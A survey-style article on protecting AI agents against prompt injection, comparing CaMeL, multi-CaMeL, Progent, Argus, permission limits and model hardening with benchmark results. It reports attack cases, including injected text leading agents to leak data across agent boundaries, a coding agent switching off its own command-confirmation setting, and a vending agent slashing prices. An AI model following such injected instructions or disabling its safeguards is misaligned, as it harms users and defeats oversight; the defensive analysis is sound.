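Simpler defences gave partial protection or none. An injection classifier detected none of the 108 attacks. A permission-policy system without flow tracking let 22.2 per cent of attacks succeed. Another defence added random tags to the names of trusted fields so that outsiders could not imitate them. It reduced attack success to 28.7 per cent and still let the agent complete 83.3 per cent of ordinary tasks.

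### Agents that pass messages to one another

Larger agent systems often have a coordinating agent that gives work to specialised ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. A database agent retrieved the records, which contained hidden instructions. Neither agent's planner saw the records, but the coordinator included a summary of them in its request to a notification agent, whose planner treats requests from the coordinator as coming from its user. The notification agent then sent the data to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

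Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They also argue that in any hierarchy of such agents, if some tool returns untrusted data and users can ask for ordinary chains of steps, some user request will expose a planner to that data.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, separates each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if any of their text depends on a tool result. The data keeps its labels when it reaches the receiving agent, whose planner cannot see it.

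The researchers split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested five language models with 949 attacks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent represents about nine attacks, all of which involved boundary laundering.

The averages combine very different results for individual models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1 but never on GPT-5.5. The attacks were not designed to defeat multi-CaMeL, so the result for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that the model is safe without such protection. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so the experiment tested whether outsiders could add steps to a plan. Corrupted values like those in Choi and colleagues' study could still have caused harm.

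### What the separation costs

CaMeL has performed very well against AgentDojo's standard attacks. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers counted two injections as successful in their own evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document specified, and the attacker had changed the document. The developers consider this outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark mistook the quotation for a successful attack. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on 629 attacked tasks and found no successful attacks.

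It is less clear how much useful work the agent can still do. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of completed tasks in the original CaMeL and FIDES studies at up to 30 per cent. Later tests by other researchers found fewer completed tasks than that suggests. In the *SecureClaw* rerun, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues found that switching on the policies halved the number of banking tasks completed, to 18 of 48 runs. Both teams adapted the software to their own test setups and were also evaluating a competing system. Choi and colleagues had no competing system to promote and saw a similarly low rate in strict mode, so the loss is probably real.

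Some loss of capability is unavoidable if the plan has to come first. A user may ask the assistant to complete the tasks on a to-do list, but the planner can't know which tools to use until it has read the list. An ordinary agent can respond to an unexpected result with a new step, while CaMeL can only follow the branches already in its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this limitation caused most of the failures on ordinary tasks. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

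Planning ahead is especially hard when an agent works through a screen. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' performance on a test of computer use.

The planner also needs to know the form of each tool's results in advance, whereas ordinary agents can learn it by looking at the results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description. This is needed only once for a given set of tools, but many published tool servers don't supply the information.

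Someone must also write and update the policies. If a policy is too strict, the assistant will keep asking for permission, which brings back the problem of users approving requests without reading them. Willison is wary of any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies, which he finds hard to get right even after two decades in the field.

CaMeL also uses more computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task.

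### Ways to reduce the cost

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the loss. Many real agents ask the user to approve every consequential action, but benchmarks compare a protected agent that gets no help from a user with an unprotected one whose every action is in effect approved. An agent that tracks labels needs approval only for actions its policies don't allow.

The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES and tells the planner which labels and policies apply, so the planner can avoid reading untrusted text before an important step. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without approvals, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Users can also endorse a piece of data, which marks it as trusted. For an email listing ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

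These savings in effort are real, but the researchers assumed that users would approve whatever a successful task required and did not test whether people notice an attack. Endorsement also makes each decision riskier, because a user who endorses an email vouches for all of its text, including any hidden text, and the planner then reads it as trusted.

Another way to save effort is to reject bad plans before they run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds this step to CaMeL. The software converts the planner's program into a map of every point the program can reach and every step between those points. A model checker then examines all possible paths through the map for any that break a rule.

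Suppose a company requires its security team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Under CaMeL, the agent might investigate an alert at length before a check at the last step reveals that its plan omitted the approval. CaMeLoT detects the omission before any tool runs and sends the planner a description of the faulty path so that it can correct the program. Because no tool has run, this feedback contains nothing from outside text. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as a requirement to close or escalate every incident ticket, which CaMeL's checks on individual calls cannot easily express.

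Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, still can't be checked until the program runs. CaMeLoT also assumes that a loop might repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. It helps when the planner missed an acceptable plan, but it can't make a task possible if the policies forbid it.

The same limit applies to the argument that better planners will make these designs reduce task success less. There is good evidence that stronger models are better at planning without seeing untrusted data. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the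 two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two.

Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies, however, so their results show only that stronger models lose less performance from having to plan in advance. Policies block forbidden actions however good the planner is. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL's policies with two models, and each completed 18 of 48 runs. As planners improve, policies will probably account for a larger share of the remaining performance loss.

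Policies can be less restrictive if they take the user's request into account. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROPE* that a fixed rule against outside sources blocks tasks that legitimately depend on them. In their system, before the agent starts, a language model that sees only the user's request and other trusted information decides where each sensitive value may come from. If the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, a payment address may come from a message that the mail system has authenticated as Alice's, but not from an unauthenticated message in her name. Ordinary software then checks each value, and the agent remains free to choose its own steps.

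On the AgentDyn benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 46.7 to 36.7 per cent. This drop in task completion is much smaller than in the CaMeL reruns, although the benchmarks and models differ. ROPE's protection depends on authenticating senders reliably, and it does not cover false statements in the agent's answer to the user.

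Garby and colleagues' own agent relaxes the policies in a similar way, by letting the planner endorse particular data before the agent reads it. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the framework blocked the attack but also blocked honest requests to pay a bill from a file, because the label records that the payment details came from the file, which is true whether or not someone has tampered with it.

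## Limiting permissions, network access and execution

Even when a framework keeps untrusted text away from the planner, some harmful actions get through, such as a payment that uses a corrupted value but breaks no policy. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. If the mail assistant's credentials don't allow it to delete calendar entries, a request to delete them will fail whether it came from the user, a stranger's email or a mistake by the model.

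The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its task requires. The table lists the main ways to apply it to an agent.

| Limit | What enforces it | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The service that accepts them | Calls outside the permitted scope or after the expiry time | Misuse within the scope before they expire |
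| Only the tools a task needs | The agent framework | Calls to all other tools | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Read-only access | The database or service | Changes and deletions | Theft of anything the agent can read |
| Sandbox for files and processes | The operating system | Access to files and programs outside the sandbox | Damage inside it, and actions by tools that run elsewhere |
| Restricted outbound connections | A firewall or proxy | Contact with unapproved destinations | Data sent to approved destinations |
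| Confirmation by the user | The agent framework and the user | Actions the user rejects | Harmful actions the user approves |

Narrowing a credential's scope helps against both credential theft and injected instructions. A short lifetime mainly helps when someone steals the credential and tries to use it later. It does little against an injected instruction, because the agent acts on the instruction while the credential is still valid.

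None of these limits works if the agent can change it. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe a flaw in the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The agent had write access to its own settings file, and injected instructions led it to switch off an architectural control, the confirmation it needed before running commands. It then ran a command the attacker had specified.

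### Three capabilities that allow data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recommends that an agent not combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. If one of the three is missing, an injected instruction cannot steal the data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) extends this idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check should approve the agent's actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

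The rules differ in their third item. Willison's covers only communication, because his rule is about data theft, while Meta's also covers making changes. Under Willison's rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers and can delete calendar entries, but can't send anything, is safe from theft. Meta's rule would require supervision, because a hostile email could still make the assistant delete the user's calendar entries.

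The mail assistant has all three properties. The table shows what happens when its developer removes one at a time.

| Removed capability | Attacks that disappear | Attacks that remain | Useful tasks that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: the model sees only mail from approved senders | Instructions in strangers' mail | Instructions from an approved sender's stolen account, or in text that an approved sender forwards | Summarising and answering mail from new people |
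| Private data: the assistant uses a separate mailbox and can't open the user's own mail or calendar | Theft of the user's correspondence | Spam or fraud sent from the separate mailbox | Almost everything that involves the user's own mail |
| Sending and changing: the assistant only reads and writes drafts | Forwarded mail and deleted calendar entries | False summaries | Automatic replies and calendar updates |

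Under the first restriction, the assistant can fully carry out the user's earlier request about Thursday's meeting, because Dana is an approved sender. Under the second, it can't find Dana's reply. Under the third, it can report that Dana has confirmed and prepare the calendar entry and the message to the team, but the user has to save the entry and send the message. A list of approved senders causes little inconvenience for someone who mostly writes to colleagues, but a shop owner whose customers are mostly strangers would do better with the restriction to drafts.

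Meta also suggests a compromise in which the assistant can write freely to trusted recipients but needs approval to write to anyone else. It could then tell the team about the meeting without asking.

An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it might search the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The loss has to be permanent because text from the web is still in the model's input. If the agent could communicate again after reading the files, an instruction in that text could make it send out the files' contents.

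The rule is harder to apply to work that runs unattended, as Meta acknowledges. An assistant that sorts an inbox overnight has all three properties and no supervision, because even moving a message to a folder counts as a change. Meta also describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, since an agent with only two of the properties can still have far more access than it needs.

### Permissions that follow the task

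It is hard to decide in advance how much access an agent needs, because its purpose changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, which have a fixed purpose, so their developers can list the necessary permissions before anyone installs them. If a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing code, the agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. The agent's framework could clear the model's input and work out new permissions from the second request, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the framework keeps the input, untrusted text in it might influence the new permissions.

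Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address this problem with a policy that changes as the task proceeds. The policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. Software checks every tool call against it and blocks any call that no rule permits. A language model writes the rules, but software decides how to handle each change to them. In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

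1. The policy model sees only the user's request and the available tools. It permits a search for Alice's email and nothing else.
2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. This expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy model proposes to allow posts only to that name. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
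4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

If the policy model were also misled in the last step, it might propose a rule that allowed the email. That rule would expand the agent's permissions, and the approver could refuse it.

Progent classifies a policy change as a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion and requires approval. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

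With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent without substantially reducing utility. It reduced the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench, although that benchmark has faults that make agents look more vulnerable than they are.

To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically. The solver's check therefore had no effect on what the agent could do, and monotonic confinement did not produce these results. The 1.0 per cent mainly shows that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules even after reading injected text. The initial policy alone provided much of the protection. When the researchers kept it fixed throughout the task, attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5 per cent.

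Automatically refusing every expansion was safer than approving every one, and having a person review them reduced attack success to zero. However, Shi and colleagues assumed that this person was security-conscious, would never give the agent unrestricted use of a payment tool and would reject any malicious recipient. The result therefore shows what careful approval could achieve and may not hold for ordinary users. Encouragingly, only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval, but that figure does not show how many requests a user would see in a day.

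Progent also can't stop an attacker who stays within the task's permissions. If the user asks the agent to book a hotel, a review planted by an attacker might lead it to choose a worse one without breaking any rule. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks of this kind from their AgentDojo tests.

### A test of Progent with an adaptive attack

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues pointed out that most evaluations of controls outside the model rely on fixed attacks. Many model-level defences had also looked strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks and found that attack success increased only slightly.

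Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy model. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack was designed to make the policy model permit the attacker's action. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate followed by the share of users' tasks completed under attack, both in per cent.

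| Task group | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 / 31.9 | 1.9 / 31.9 | 3.7 / 31.0 |
| Slack | 58.3 / 47.5 | 10.8 / 20.8 | 4.2 / 19.2 |
| Office work | 0.0 / 56.3 | 0.0 / 28.5 | 0.0 / 27.1 |
| Average | 25.8 / 45.2 | 4.2 / 27.1 | 2.6 / 25.8 |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive attack is a weak test because on average it succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to reassure the policy model also made the agent less likely to act. They did not try attacks that mislead both models or that use only tools the task already permits, either of which might work better.

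The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent's security, since the model ignored the injected instructions even without a defence. With Progent, the share of tasks completed fell by about half. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, so the small model may be bad at writing policies. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers who ran these tests work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools based on the same general approach, but they report these drawbacks openly.

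### Agents built for a narrower job

A developer who knows what an agent is for can build the limits into its design and avoid having a model write rules for each task. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think that agents meant to do anything are unlikely to offer reliable security while they depend on current language models. They recommend designs in which an agent that has read untrusted text can no longer trigger any consequential action. Two of their six patterns are Willison's division between a privileged and a quarantined model and the program-writing approach that CaMeL uses. The other four are simpler:

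- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent might be able to link to a customer's last order or open the password settings. Text in the order can't affect the agent, but the agent also can't answer a question about the order.
- **Plan, then execute.** As in CaMeL, the model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data, but as a simple list instead of a program. If the mail assistant has to send today's schedule to the user's manager, a hostile calendar entry can change what the email says but can't add a recipient.
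- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. An agent looking for invoices could use this to check every file. A hostile file might get itself accepted as an invoice, but it could not affect the decision about any other file.
- **Context minimisation.** The framework removes text from the model's input once the model no longer needs it. A car dealer's agent might turn a customer's message into a database search and then discard the message, so that hidden instructions in it can't persuade the model to offer a large discount.

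In the last step of the invoice example, another model writes an email about the selected files. If that model reads the files, a hostile file can still mislead it. To prevent this, the framework would have to attach the files without showing their text to the model.

These designs are less flexible than Progent because a developer has to anticipate each kind of task. In return, no model decides during the task whether the agent should have more permissions.

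### Limits in the operating system

When a tool can run any command, rules about tool calls give less information about what the agent can do. The framework receives the command, but the command may start other programs that read files or contact the internet. The operating system can detect each of these operations because a program must use it to open a file or make a connection.

In November 2026, Kashyap and colleagues introduced Argus, a defence that runs partly inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It works as follows:

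1. Argus records the user's request as it arrives, for example through the keyboard, so that a web page or tool result can't pass as a request.
2. A language model that sees only this request lists the files and websites it names and what the user wants done with them. A request to summarise a report gives the agent the right to read the report but not to delete it. Ordinary software discards any permission to change or delete a file that the user's own words don't support.
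3. Argus pauses risky operations before they take effect. These include sending data over the network, changing files outside the working folder, and deleting files that existed before the session.
4. The operation continues if the user's request or an administrator's list permits it. Otherwise, a second language model decides whether it fits the request and must be at least 70 per cent confident to allow it.
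5. If the operation fails these checks, Argus stops only the program responsible, and the agent can try another way. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

Argus also tracks sensitive files. Once a program has read a stored password, Argus no longer automatically accepts a destination on the administrator's list. The user must have named the destination, or the second model must approve it.

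Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with a coding agent on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless tasks, running each five times. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of the five runs. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Argus |
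|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.6 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 98.4 / 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1 | 27.8 | 4.7 | 100.0 / 98.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.8 / 96.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 61.9 | 37.3 | 27.9 | 98.4 / 97.6 |

The totals in the table are recalculated from the results for each type of attack, because several published totals omit 15 scenarios in which the attacker tries to disable the monitor. The published success rate for attacks on an unprotected Claude Opus 4.7 is only 8.1 per cent, so the published figures understate how much Argus helped. No attack disabled Argus.

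Argus stopped all 15 attacks that used injected text to try to make GPT-5.1 run an attacker's command. However, 12 of 15 attacks still succeeded when they used text in search results to try to send information elsewhere. These attacks use the same file reads and web requests as ordinary work, so operating-system activity is less useful for identifying them, and the second language model often has to decide. In those cases Argus, like a filter, depends on a model recognising an attack.

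The total for GPT-5.1 also includes 15 scenarios that place the malicious instruction in the user's own request, and the attack succeeded in 14 of them. Argus treats that request as its source of authority, so it isn't designed to stop such attacks. Without these scenarios, the success rate with Argus falls from 38.9 to about 32 per cent.

Argus preserved utility well. With GLM-5.2, it raised a false alarm in 12 of the 43 harmless tasks, including every harmless web task, yet the agent completed nearly as many tasks under attack as before. The agent could usually recover because Argus stopped one program and left the rest of the session running.

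In the same tests with GPT-5.1, attacks against CaMeL succeeded in 45.2 per cent of scenarios, and the agent completed 77.0 per cent of its tasks. Argus did better on both measures, but its developers also wrote the benchmark. The two systems differed in attack success by only eight of 126 scenarios, so the difference in task completion is more convincing.

Argus would help the mail assistant less than it would help a coding agent. Messages to Dana and to a stranger use the same connection to the mail provider, so a rule that permits that connection permits both. The limit on recipients therefore has to be in the mail tool or at the provider.

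### Choosing controls for OpenClaw

Developers therefore need to know which routes an attack could take before they choose where to put a limit. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one way to find these routes, using the personal assistant OpenClaw. In its hypothetical example, a developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' email, query the customer database and run commands. The developer instructs it through the messaging app Telegram.

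The method uses attack trees, which start with a harm, such as the theft of customer records, and branch into what an attacker must achieve and the ways to achieve it. To steal the records, a malicious customer has to both mislead the model and get the data out.

Van hamme and colleagues rate every route as low, moderate or high in likelihood. For each of the two goals, they use the rating of the easiest route, because an attacker can choose it. For the whole attack, they use the lower of the two results, because both goals are necessary:

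likelihood of theft = min(easiest way to mislead the model, easiest way to get data out)

Making either goal difficult therefore reduces the risk. The developer can't do much about the first because the agent has to read customers' email, so the useful controls are those that keep data from leaving.

The researchers then combine likelihood with the severity of the harm to get a risk score from 1 to 9. The table shows how different controls change this score.

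| Harm | Control | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer steals other customers' records | Sandbox without network access | 9 | 9 |
| A customer steals other customers' records | Approved email recipients, and removal of links that carry data | 9 | 3 |
| A competitor overloads the database | Limits on the cost and number of queries | 9 | 3 |
| The model corrupts bookings by mistake | Read-only database access | 6 | 3 |

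The sandbox doesn't reduce the risk of data theft because it covers only some of the tools. It stops commands from contacting the internet, but OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and can still send email. Telegram also loads images automatically, so an image address in the agent's answer can carry data to another server. A developer who saw only that the agent's commands had no network access might wrongly conclude that the data was safe.

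The list of approved recipients may also protect less than its score suggests. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and a support agent must be able to write to customers. If the list includes all of them, the agent can still send the stolen records to the attacker in an ordinary reply. It would be safer to give the agent access only to the records of the customer it is answering.

The mistaken changes to bookings can happen without an attacker. In the example, the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the model writes a command that cancels the paid ones too. Read-only access would prevent this, but it would also prevent the cancellations the developer wanted. Van hamme and colleagues offer an alternative in which the database prepares the change and the developer confirms it before it becomes permanent.

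The scores are expert judgements, not measurements. They help rank the controls, but a drop from 9 to 3 does not mean that theft becomes three times less likely.

### Permitted destinations and actions

A limit on outbound network access is only useful if it covers every route by which data can leave. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 demonstration by the company PromptArmor against Google's code editor Antigravity. Hidden text on a web page led the Gemini model to collect passwords and code from the user's project. The data then left through the editor's built-in browser agent. Blocking network access only for commands would not have closed this route.

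Even complete coverage does not control what an agent sends to an approved recipient. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, give the example of medical information, which belongs in a health application but not in a message to a restaurant booking service. A firewall that allows traffic to the booking service also lets the medical details through. An attacker can also collect data through an approved website that lets anyone upload files or open an account.

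Tran and colleagues propose placing a separate program, called a sidecar, between each agent and everything it communicates with. The agent starts with no permission to send data. A central policy system then grants it narrow permissions that specify the destination, kind of data and purpose. The sidecar can allow a message, remove part of it, block it or ask the user.

This is a proposal without test results. Some of its checks could be exact, such as a rule that no card number may go to a booking service. Others require a judgment about whether a piece of text suits its purpose, and Tran and colleagues would send those cases to a separate component that may use a language model. That component can still misunderstand the text, even though the agent does not control it.

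Browser agents have a related problem, because a rule about clicks does little to control what the clicks do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that instead checks the messages the browser sends to a website. A click that posts a comment and a click that deletes a project may look alike on the screen but produce different messages. Writing the rules still requires information from the site's developers about what the messages mean.

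### Asking the user

If no rule determines whether to allow an action, the framework can ask the user. Confirmation works best when the user sees the exact action, such as the recipient and full text of an email, and can tell whether it is right. Choi and colleagues attacked coding agents and showed how confirmation fails when a model already misled by corrupted data explains the action to the user.

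Users can also stop paying attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Meta says its own rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Christodorescu and colleagues count human error among the causes of two of the 11 attacks they review. These warnings are plausible, but none of the three works measures how often people approve a harmful action. Shi and colleagues' experiments cover only two extremes, a user who approves everything and one who makes no serious mistakes.

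The framework can interrupt the user less often by letting routine actions proceed within strict limits and requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo or go beyond the original task. Progent requires approval only when the agent's permissions would grow, and Meta's compromise requires it only for unfamiliar recipients. A user who approves everything would defeat both safeguards, but the fixed limits on credentials and connections would still apply.

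Some products now leave most approval decisions to software. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026. In this mode, a classifier approves actions. It avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but it can misjudge actions, so its approval should not be able to widen the agent's credentials or open new network connections.

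## Whether model defences can replace architectural controls

A developer who lets a classifier approve an agent's actions is already using a model in place of part of an architectural control. If models keep getting better at resisting injected instructions, developers could also give agents broader credentials, open network access and a planner that reads email. These agents would be more useful and easier to build, but their security would depend mostly on the model's resistance to injection.

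### The case for relying on the model

In tests, attacks succeed far less often than they used to, and training now lowers their success rate without obvious harm to the model's other abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red was rewarded for each successful attack, while the models it attacked were rewarded for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, and scored above 97 per cent on several tests of instructions hidden in web pages and developer tools. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. Results like this explain headlines such as The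 Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which refers to Anthropic's tests of 129 browser scenarios, in which no attack succeeded.

Architectural controls, by contrast, can stop an agent from completing most of its ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo. With Progent, the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 46.7 to 6.7 per cent. People will switch off a control that stops an agent from doing more than four-fifths of what it did before.

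The controls are also hard to set up correctly, even for a company that builds both the model and the sandbox. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along outbound routes it had deliberately allowed.

Any permissions broad enough to make an agent useful will also allow some harmful actions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a test in which a user asked the company's browser agent for an out-of-office reply, and an email containing injected instructions led it to send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. A rule limiting mail to known contacts would have allowed the letter.

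GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine that an AI agent runs in OpenAI's office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. Both prices were within the architectural limit, because the system allowed prices as low as 50 cents.

These last two examples show that fixed rules are not enough, though they can still help. Better rules, such as a minimum price based on an item's cost and a check that only the buyer can cancel an order, would have helped with the vending machine. The resignation letter is harder because it differs from a legitimate email to the chief executive only in its text and in what the user wanted. A model, or a user who reads the letter before it is sent, has to make that judgement.

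### What the low rates leave out

Making a model more resistant to attack does not fix flaws that are independent of the model, such as open tool servers and altered tool code. For flaws that do depend on the model, measured attack success rates reflect the particular attackers used in the test. OpenAI repeated the set-up of the Gray Swan competition with GPT-5.1 as the target and had both people and GPT-Red look for attacks. The people succeeded in 13 per cent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 per cent. A test with only the human attackers would therefore have found no successful attack in most of the scenarios where GPT-Red succeeded.

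GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 0.05 per cent calls for the same caution, because it was measured against GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had used to train the model. The test environments were new to GPT-Red, but an attacker trained afterwards against GPT-5.6 Sol might do much better, and OpenAI plans to build stronger attackers. The average can also hide higher failure rates for particular attacks. One class of direct attack that had succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 now has a success rate "below 10%" on GPT-5.6 Sol, which could still be far above 0.05 per cent.

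The figure also covers attacks that are easier for the model to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content, which is how they reach an agent.

### A small rate over many messages

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any product. Suppose the mail assistant follows the instructions in 0.1 per cent of hostile messages and reads 1,000 such messages. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it follows at least one is

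1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. For a single agent the real figure is usually lower, because attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

If better training halves the rate to 0.05 per cent, the chance over 1,000 messages falls to 39 per cent. After 2,000 messages it is back at 63 per cent, so halving the rate only doubles the number of messages an attacker needs for the same chance of success. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over the first 1,000 messages, the rate would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the original.

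Removing the outbound channel leaves the assistant with no way to deliver what it finds, although it is still just as likely to follow a hostile message. The table assumes that every successful message would lead to theft if the channel were open.

| Setting | Chance that the assistant follows at least one message | Chance that data leaves through the assistant | Stranger calling an unauthenticated tool server |
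|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per message | 63% | 63% | Succeeds |
| 0.05% per message | 39% | 39% | Succeeds |
| 0.1% per message, no outbound channel | 63% | 0% | Succeeds |

The last column stays the same because neither the stranger's request nor the server's reply passes through the model. Requiring a login would fix that column and leave the others unchanged.

The chance of theft in the third row is zero only if the developer has closed every route. If the developer overlooks one that a tenth of the successful messages happen to use, the chance is about 10 per cent. Once attackers learn which route is open, they will all use it, and the chance returns to 63 per cent. Attackers adapt to architectural controls as well as to models, but a developer can list the routes and close them, which is not possible for all the texts that might mislead a model.

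Attackers may also get fewer than 1,000 attempts. David C expects that they will usually have to refine an attack by trying it on the target agent, and recommends logging failed tool calls so that defenders notice the early attempts. These logs would not show attempts made on a private copy of the agent.

### CaMeL and model-level defences on five models

AutoDojo is one of the few tests of both kinds of defence against the same attacks. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models, using AgentDojo's standard static attack and an adaptive one. In the adaptive attack, a language model revised the injected text over six rounds, using data on how often earlier versions had worked but no information about which defence was in place. This attacker is much weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, and closer to an outsider with a modest budget.

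The table compares an undefended agent with agents using CaMeL or one of two model-level defences, a reminder that restates the user's request and the Protect AI classifier. Adaptive attacks had a lower average success rate against the classifier than against any of the other five prompting and filtering methods. Each cell gives the percentage of 57 ordinary tasks completed without an attack, followed by the percentage of 389 cases in which the static and the adaptive attack succeeded.

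| Model | No defence | Reminder | Protect AI classifier | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 / 58.6 / 52.4 | 68.4 / 39.3 / 40.4 | 47.4 / 7.2 / 15.4 | 26.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
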